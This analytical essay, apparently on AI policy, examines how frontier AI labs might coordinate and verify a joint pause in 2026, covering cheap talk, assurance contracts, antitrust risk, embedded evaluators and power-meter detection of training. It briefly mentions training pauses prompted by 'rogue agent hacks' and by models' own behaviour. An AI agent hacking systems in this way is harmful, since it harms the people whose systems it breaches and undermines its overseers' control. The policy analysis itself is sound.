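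Trump's opposition was just as public as the lab heads' agreement. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that he first attributed the concerns to "very negative forces", and on 14 September called the idea behind pacing a "sick conspiracy". Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support. Trump's public response made it common knowledge among the labs that this support would be hard to get.

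### What the labs did next

The clearest result concerned outside evaluators. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them, and Amodei wrote that the White House Accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

The statements are harder to credit with slowing anyone down, because both companies had begun to slow some of their work before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic had paused some training by 2 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

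In the autumn, OpenAI also paused training for a second time and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run. In November, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, so Anthropic's words and actions have at least some link.

None of this was a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's training pauses were responses to its own models' behaviour, and Anthropic tied any longer delay to its own progress on safety and security. Neither company made its delay conditional on a rival's, and neither appears to have slowed because the other did.

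Both also continued to expand. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Rivals looking for signs of restraint would have found few that day, though this doesn't show that either company was insincere, since a company can expand its business while slowing its research.

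### A first step or cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Musk's three words come close to cheap talk, and Grech argues that he gave up nothing by saying them.

Even lab heads who did not intend to slow down had reasons to endorse the essay. They wanted their rivals to slow down, as labs in a prisoner's dilemma would, and they were under political pressure. Members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

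Amodei had more to lose by speaking out than Musk did, but critics doubted him too. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. The delay could be a real sacrifice, though a company that can raise $30 billion privately may have little need to list.

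The value of an endorsement depends on how likely an insincere lab head would have been to give one. Suppose that before 12 September, Amodei thought there was a 50% chance that a given rival would really slow down if the others did. Suppose also that a willing rival was certain to endorse his essay, and that an unwilling one would do so with probability *q*. After an endorsement, the chance that the rival is willing is

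0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*)

| Chance that an unwilling rival would endorse the essay (*q*) | Chance that a rival who endorsed it is willing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

If *q*, the chance that a lab head who did not want a coordinated slowdown would endorse one anyway, were 100%, Amodei would have learned nothing from the endorsements. Zuckerberg's refusal suggests that *q* was lower, since it showed that a lab head who did not want a slowdown could say so. But in the version of the pausing game where a lab has to be 90% sure of its rival, *q* would have to be 11% or less. That seems too optimistic, given how many other reasons the lab heads had to sound cautious that week.

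Even so, the statements may have been a useful first step. They made it easier for labs to discuss a slowdown openly, gave employees and legislators statements they could hold the lab heads to, and showed which companies were likely to resist. The industry also moved quickly on evaluators. Anthropic made its commitment at 10:00 on 12 September, Altman promised to match it two and a half hours later, and on 29 September six companies signed a text that included outside evaluators.

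It is more doubtful that the statements were necessary. The four lab heads could have told each other the same things in private, with just as much reason to doubt each other's sincerity. Speaking publicly meant that everyone else heard them too, including a president who was hostile to the idea of a pause.

Altman's promise on evaluators was more useful than his agreement about pacing, because he promised a specific action that a rival had already promised to take, and outsiders could later check whether he had kept his promise.

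## Ways to start a pause together, and the antitrust problem

None of the labs' 2026 statements explained how rivals would stop together. Suppose three labs, A, B and C, want to pause for 90 days, and each would stop if it were sure the other two would. They still need a procedure, and the most natural promise they could make doesn't provide one.

### "I will pause if and only if the others pause"

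Anthropic has come close to making this promise. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) quotes the company's June essay on having an option to pause. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and there were ways to verify it.

Suppose all three labs go further, and each promises to pause if and only if the other two do. They all keep their promises if all three pause, but also if none of them does, because then no lab has two paused rivals. Any other outcome breaks at least one promise. If A and B paused while C kept working, for example, all three would break their promises.

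In Gonczarowski and Moses's terms, the promises make the three pauses co-occur, but the pauses also count as co-occurring if none of them ever happens. The equation that defines common knowledge has unwanted solutions too. Halpern and Moses could exclude those by definition, but a definition can't determine what the labs do. The labs are all working when they make their promises, so if each waits to see the others stop, none of them ever will.

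Suppose instead that each lab signs a statement saying, "I will pause on 1 March if all three labs have signed by the day before." Each lab's pause depends on the signatures, but no signature depends on a pause, so the conditions aren't circular. If all three labs have signed by the end of 28 February, they all have to pause; otherwise none has to.

The text has to count signatures rather than firm commitments. If A's promise took effect only once B was firmly committed, and B's only once A was, neither promise would ever take effect.

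The labs also need time to find out who has signed. If C signed a minute before midnight, the news might reach A at once but B only the next morning. A would then stop on time while B carried on, thinking C had refused. The labs can prevent this by closing the list earlier. If news is certain to reach everyone within a day, they could close it at the end of 27 February.

### Assurance contracts

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. People promise to contribute to a shared project if enough others do, and they owe nothing if too few sign. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

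The table shows what lab A gains in the pausing game if the contract binds its signers and takes effect only when every lab signs. As before, *b* is the gain from a joint pause.

| | All the other labs sign | At least one other lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | *b* | 0 |
| A does not sign | 0 | 0 |

Signing is sometimes better for A and never worse. The loss from pausing alone, *c*, is not in the table because no lab ever pauses alone. A can therefore sign without being 50% or 90% sure of its rivals.

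This is true even if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab can't race ahead of paused rivals by refusing to sign, because its refusal cancels the pause for everyone. But the contract must be binding, or a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would sign and then cheat.

Requiring every signature gives each lab a veto, which is a serious drawback because Meta's Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. Suppose there are five labs and the contract takes effect once four sign. The other four could then pause without Meta. But a lab that expected the other four to sign might stay out and race ahead while they were paused. If two labs reasoned this way, only three would sign and the contract wouldn't take effect.

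Another weakness is that A gains nothing by signing if it expects somebody else to refuse. In practice, signing also has drawbacks, such as lawyers' fees and worried investors, so A might not sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant* assurance contract, in which the organiser pays the signers if too few sign. The top right entry in the table would then be more than zero, and A would do better by signing, whatever the others did. However, it is hard to think of an organiser who could offer a leading AI lab enough money to influence its decision.

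### Five ways to begin

The table compares five procedures the labs might use to stop on 1 March.

| Procedure | What a lab knows while others are still deciding | When the labs know that the pause will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement with a start date | What its rivals have told it privately | When the last signed copy reaches them |
| Signatures that a third party holds and releases together | Only its own decision | When the third party releases the full set |
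| Public pledge with a threshold | How many have signed so far | When they see the count reach the threshold |
| Government order | Possibly nothing about its rivals' wishes | When the government publishes the order |
| Conditional commitments, one after another | What earlier labs have promised | The last lab knows at once, and the others when they see its promise |

A private agreement can give companies the knowledge they need to pause together, as long as a dated message is certain to reach them in time. Its main weakness is that a company can break it in secret. If C changes its mind on 27 February, it can carry on working without any customer or journalist knowing that it has broken a promise. The executives who signed may also lack the power to stop their companies.

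A third party, such as a law firm, can protect labs from the embarrassment of being the only one willing to stop. It collects the signatures, reveals nothing until it has all of them, and then sends everyone the full set. The joint letter that 39 flu researchers signed in 2012 gave them similar protection. The protection is weaker in small groups. If there are only two labs and the deadline passes with no signatures released, a lab that signed knows that the other refused. The law firm might also leak the names or fail to reach one of the labs. Releasing the signatures several days before the pause starts leaves time to contact a lab that was missed.

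With a public pledge, early signers risk angering investors before they know whether anyone will join them. Each lab can see how many others have signed and may prefer to wait, so the count may stall just below the threshold. Nobody can predict when the last signature needed will come, so the pledge should start the pause a fixed number of days after that signature.

A government order doesn't need the labs' consent, and it can change their incentives as well as what they know. Suppose a lab gains *b* if it pauses along with its rivals and *t* if it keeps working while they pause. Pausing is then the better choice if the expected penalty for working is more than *t* − *b*. For example, if *t* is three times *b*, a fine of five times *b* is enough as long as regulators catch more than 40% of violations.

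Fortune reported that government export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026. But withdrawing finished models is easier to check than halting research. An order to pause can also fail if a court blocks it, the government doesn't enforce it, or an important lab is in another country. President Trump's hostility to pacing makes an American order unlikely for now.

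The labs could also commit in turn. A might announce on 1 February that it will pause on 1 March if B and C make the same promise by 20 February. B then makes the same promise about A and C, and C makes it about A and B. A risks little by going first because its promise lapses if either of the others refuses. C has the most power because it knows that its answer will decide whether the pause happens. It might demand an exception for a training run it has already begun. The promises may also fail to match, as in 1958, when the United States offered to stop nuclear tests for a year and the Soviet government demanded a permanent ban.

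### A pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, sets a threshold for employees instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab signed the same statement. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests including seven labs, among them Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Stopping could mean taking unpaid leave, walking out, or turning up but working only on safety.

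Until the pledge took effect, a website would keep the signers' names secret and show how many people had signed at each lab, without identifying the labs. Researchers could therefore see support growing without risking their jobs.

The pledge isn't circular, because its condition is about signatures. It has no start date, though signers could see from the published counts when the threshold was close. A larger problem is that the pledge requires *N* signatures from every lab, so too few signatures at any one lab would block it. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny if they sign. In the United States, many researchers are on visas that give them 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The website would also have to check where signers worked without alerting their employers, and the proposal includes no way to do this.

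One reader objected that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers. The proposer answered that labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. A walkout would achieve little once AI does most of the research.

### When one lab's failed test stops the rest

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ties the start of a pause to a discovery instead of a date. The scheme has five steps:

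1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
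4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | How other labs hear of a failed test | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The results become public | Nobody, though there is public pressure | Each lab for itself |
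| Pausing agreement | The lab tells them | The labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" ranks voluntary pausing below the other versions. It describes the mutual auditor as particularly promising because that option seems both useful and achievable, and it argues that the law should eventually require developers to pause.

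The events of 2026 support their low opinion of voluntary pauses. OpenAI's two training pauses became public, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have paused in response.

In all four versions, the lab whose model fails stops first, so it only needs to be confident enough that its rivals will soon follow. The more serious problem arises before it stops, because a lab that tests its own models may be the only one that knows about a failure, and it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Having an auditor run the tests removes that temptation, but labs that can choose their auditor may look for the most lenient one.

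The scheme is open to other kinds of abuse. Labs could train models to pass the tests without making them safe. A leading lab could fake a failed test to hold back its rivals, and a lagging lab could welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers as partial remedies.

A pause could also achieve less than it seems to. Nobody has settled which models count as "similar", and a lab could develop better methods on small models during the pause, then advance suddenly once it ended. Even a lab bound by contract to stop may choose to pay the penalty and continue. Alaga and Schuett think most of these problems are manageable, but they single out antitrust law as an obstacle that could make the scheme fail.

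### How US antitrust law treats a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

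Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people outside the deal. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

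The antitrust risk depends on the procedure. Of Alaga and Schuett's four versions, Felstead considers voluntary pausing the safest for labs acting without a law, because a company that decides for itself has made no agreement. A pausing agreement is the riskiest. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output. A legal requirement would largely remove the problem, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring.

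Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. An assurance contract, for example, protects a lab from pausing alone by binding all the labs to the same terms, so it is clearly an agreement between competitors.

#### Public signals between rivals

Labs could try to avoid an agreement by announcing their intentions and watching how their rivals respond. Companies don't break section 1 merely by reacting to each other. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs have to allege more than parallel conduct.

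But an offer to a competitor isn't lawful just because it's public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the marketing company Valassis for using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC treated the invitation itself as a violation, under a law other than the Sherman Act, and Valassis settled.

The lab heads' statements of September 2026 led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They allege that paying subscribers may have suffered as a result, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

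Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and a rival's response as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement to slow down, because none of the statements named a date or a rate of progress. Altman's one specific promise, to let in outside evaluators, doesn't by itself reduce output. Vague statements are therefore safer for labs in court but less useful for coordination.

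The companies had also been in private contact. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes the work as steps to address AI safety issues. So antitrust law had not stopped the labs from talking, though they may have avoided discussing a joint halt. This counts against premise 4 of the argument for a simultaneous announcement, that the labs' private contacts are unreliable or asynchronous.

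#### Amodei's request and the official response

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, and that it would help if the government mediated. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

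US officials had been cautious even before the request. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but didn't want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. His division and the FTC also opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

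The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was openly hostile to the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that they were asking for barriers against new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, but the Trump administration later dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

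Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another American official was more open-minded and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. An American waiver would not protect labs from European law, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that labs have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

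In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrower proposal, a bill to exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption might help one lab warn the others about a dangerous capability, but it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to stop work.

Outside government, people disagree about whether labs need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether slowing AI together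 was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

### Other reasons to announce a pause

Antitrust law gives labs a reason to act in public that is separate from common knowledge. A lab that wants to avoid any agreement with its rivals can decide on its own to pause and then announce the decision. The rivals learn of it from the news rather than from a private conversation that a court might later examine.

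Antitrust law also gives the labs a reason not to announce simultaneously. If three labs published identical 90-day pauses in the same minute, a court would find it hard to believe they had decided independently. If one lab announced a pause and the others followed over the next week, the others could more plausibly say they had reacted to the news. Even that might not protect them, since the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit present that kind of sequence as an offer and its acceptance.

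Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs commit to pausing without discussing it, and that they leave out any plans to pause when they warn each other about dangerous capabilities. This is sensible legal advice, but it withholds the information a rival most needs in order to follow, so a lab that pauses on these terms risks pausing alone.

Publicity can also help keep labs in a pause. A lab that breaks a public promise risks its reputation with customers, legislators and its own staff. Employees who know what their company has promised can report a breach, and outsiders can press the labs that haven't joined. But Alaga and Schuett expect this pressure to fade as the media move on, and a lab might accept some bad press to release a very profitable new model.

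An announcement can also show that a pause isn't an ordinary cartel. A secret agreement between competitors to stop releasing products would look much worse than one with published terms, an end date and an outside auditor, even if a court condemned both.

For most of these purposes, the labs can announce their agreement after reaching it, and they don't need to do so simultaneously. Some might be legally required to disclose it. A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to disclose a major agreement outside its ordinary business. Google's parent company is listed, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a binding pause contract that included either company would probably become public within a week of signing.

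## Knowing that the others have stopped

An agreement or announcement can set the day a pause starts. But the pause has to last for weeks or months, and a lab that stops on 1 March will want to know in April whether its rivals are still stopped.

The Halpern–Moses theorem is little help in working out whether the other labs have stopped, because of two of its assumptions. One is that every agent follows the agreed rules. When General A reads "I will attack at dawn", he can conclude that General B will attack, because B's rules don't let him send that message without attacking. The other is that nobody can know something false. If lab C emails lab A to say that it has stopped training, and C might be lying, A knows what C has said but not whether it is true.

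Rivals had the same difficulty judging Altman's sincerity in September. But conduct is easier to check than intentions, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff who know about it.

### Rivals who lie

Computer scientists have also studied groups in which some members lie. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagine generals around a city who must all attack or all retreat. Their messages always arrive, but some generals are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. The loyal generals need rules that always lead them to the same decision, which must be the commander's if he is loyal.

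Without signed messages, such rules exist only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors, so none works for three labs if one of them lies. Suppose C tells A that it will pause and tells B that it won't. A then tells B that C promised to pause. B can't tell whether C gave two different answers or A is misreporting what C said.

If the generals have unforgeable signatures, A can forward C's signed message, and the honest generals can agree no matter how many others lie. A public announcement also solves this problem, because everyone reads the same text. That is an advantage over a series of private calls, but a single signed document sent to every lab has the same advantage.

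These results concern only what the loyal generals do. They still hold if a traitor signs an order to attack and then doesn't attack. Similarly, C could send A and B the same signed promise to pause but keep training. A and B would both stop training, agreeing that the pause had begun, and C could gain on them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed in September to give outside evaluators access that included offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman promised to match it, according to ABC News. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The team has six members, according to Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), an article in Ukrainian. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes,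 but it can demand redactions in a few narrow categories, one of which covers the design of its models.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Their access is more limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

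Some of the restrictions would matter a lot in a pause. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal models. A lab that broke a pause would be training that kind of model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and in a pause that refusal would worry rivals.

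All these evaluators assess how safe the models are. None has the job of checking whether a lab has stopped training, though evaluators based inside the lab would be well placed to do it.

Trade secrets need not prevent labs from knowing that their rivals have stopped. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still state its main conclusions about risk. Rivals in a pause need to learn only whether a lab has done any forbidden work. They also have to believe the evaluator, who depends on the lab for access, so it is encouraging that METR contradicted Anthropic on the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in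 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings.

### Power meters, hidden chips and staff

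Inspectors may also be able to detect training from outside a data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for finding this rhythm with an ordinary power meter. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power for the same result.

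These figures come from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23 hours of measurements from a real chip. Its system used an initial recording to learn what permitted work looks like, then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises. A serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model during the initial recording, the system may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

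Power readings are also much less useful if a building contains other computers that use a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends data centres that do only AI work, and estimates that arranging this would take one to two years. Labs that wanted to pause next month would have to rely on a simpler method.

A lab could also train somewhere the inspectors don't know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a training run spread over 130 sites in the United States, with 16 chips at each, behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. About 235,000 sites could host such a group of chips, so only about one in 1,800 would be hiding anything. The paper calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 sites during the two years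 that the run would need. Reaching that probability would take about 5,400 inspections, and so most of the two years. Even a 50% chance of finding the first site would take about five months.

Larger sites are harder to hide, though not impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work could reduce the remainder to about a million. It concludes that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult to conceal, but it cannot rule out a secret one.

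If labs don't trust any of this monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching off as a last resort, because it also ends the income from running existing models. A pause that lets labs move their research chips to safety work is much cheaper for them but harder to check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that inspectors would also have to confirm that those chips were doing safety research.

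Some research needs too few chips for a power meter to reveal it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including reviews of training code, search warrants and reports by staff, and warns that some are not ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that staff reports could work even if a developer had split its training among many small sites.

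But employees take a risk when they speak up. AIWI, which advises whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had first reported the problem internally. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation, offers an anonymous reporting line and recognises the right to go to government agencies. None of these routes lets an employee alert a rival lab, and breaking a private pause agreement might not violate any law that an agency enforces. The labs would probably need to set up their own line for employees to reach the inspector.

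### What a breach gains

As before, suppose that labs A and B each value a joint pause, here of 90 days, as much as a 20-day lead. If B secretly resumes work on the first day, and A finds out after *d* days and needs three more to restart, B gains a lead of *d* + 3 days but gives up a pause it values at 20 days of lead. B therefore benefits from breaking the agreement only if A takes more than 17 days to find out.

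A has to decide whether to stay paused without knowing what B is doing. If A stays paused, it gains 20 if B is honest and loses *d* + 3 if not. By the formula from the pausing game, A should stay paused if it thinks the probability that B is honest is at least (*d* + 3)/(*d* + 23).

| When A would find a breach | B's lead once A is working again | B's net gain from the breach | How sure of B A must be |
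|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 4 days | −16 days | 17% |
| After 7 days | 10 days | −10 days | 33% |
| After 14 days | 17 days | −3 days | 46% |
| After 30 days | 33 days | +13 days | 62% |
| Not during the pause | 90 days | +70 days | 82% |

In the last two rows, B does better by cheating, so A would need some other reason to trust B. A power meter that worked as well as the simulated one would usually put the labs in the top row, while random searches for small hidden sites would leave them near the bottom.

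The value of a lead is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and assumes, for illustration, that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A 10-day lead would then improve the odds by about 3% and a 90-day lead by about 25%. If AI were improving much faster, both figures would be higher and the acceptable delay would be shorter. Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to keep both firms slow.

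Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. In its main example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a breach that its rival doesn't find in time, and 1.0 from an open race. If a breach has a 32% chance of being found in time and leading to an open race, its expected value falls to about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. This much monitoring would deter a rival that weighs those payoffs, but a reckless rival could breach anyway and would succeed 68% of the time.

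The acceptable delay also shrinks during a long pause, because the supply of chips keeps growing and a secret programme can use them. In Gan's illustrative example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. If the two sides are equal, a cheater moves ahead at once, and monitoring can deter a breach only if the cheater needs a long lead before it can do anything decisive. The example concerns countries, but leading labs are often close to equal.

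Once A finds a breach, it still has to decide how to respond. If B stops again as soon as A confronts it, A could stay paused and accept being *d* days behind, or work for *d* days to catch up and then pause again. If B refuses to stop, A has to race or fall further behind, and it might reasonably prefer to fall behind if racing is dangerous enough. In a scenario where an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that the leading country would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

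### One report for everyone

Suppose an inspector visits labs A, B and C every week and finds that all three have stopped. If the inspector reports privately to each lab about the other two, A learns that B has stopped. But whether B stays stopped depends on what B has heard about A, and A can't see B's report. For all A knows, the inspector found A's records incomplete and told B. If A thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and that B would then restart, A can be only 80% sure that B will stay paused. If A needed to be 90% sure, it would restart, even though all three labs had kept their word.

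If the inspector sends one report to all three labs, each can see exactly what the others have read. The result of the inspection can then become common knowledge, at least if time is counted in days. An announcement by the labs could make only their promises common knowledge.

A joint report is even more useful when it reveals a violation. If the inspector catches C training and tells only A, then A may restart. B sees A training again, doesn't know why, and concludes that A has broken the agreement. If A and B receive the same report on the same day, they can respond to C without suspecting each other.

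The reports should also follow a fixed schedule. If one is due every Monday at noon and none arrives, every lab knows within minutes that something is wrong, so a lab could not use a missing report to hide that it had shut the inspector out. The labs can keep these reports confidential. METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle send both companies the same weekly statement if both agreed.

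### Does the timing of the announcement still matter?

If verification is fast, there is a good case that a coordinated pause doesn't need a simultaneous public announcement. The labs wanted an announcement because they couldn't see what their rivals were doing. Once they can, one lab can stop first and watch whether the others follow, as the United States did in 1958, and a delay of a few days does little harm. Inspections also give labs reasons to stay paused in the sixth week, long after the opening announcement.

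The argument for having both is that a power meter can show that B is not training today, but not that B has paused. Labs have gaps between training runs, so unless B has said when its pause begins, how long it lasts and what work it covers, A can't tell a pause from a gap, and an inspector doesn't know what to look for. Kimpson's method also needs an honest recording of permitted work before the pause begins. And if capabilities were doubling every day, even next-day detection might be too slow, so the labs would have to start their pauses at almost the same time as well as watch each other.

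These are good reasons to agree on terms and a date before the inspections begin. They are weaker reasons for a simultaneous public announcement, because the labs could put the same terms and date in a private contract with the inspector.
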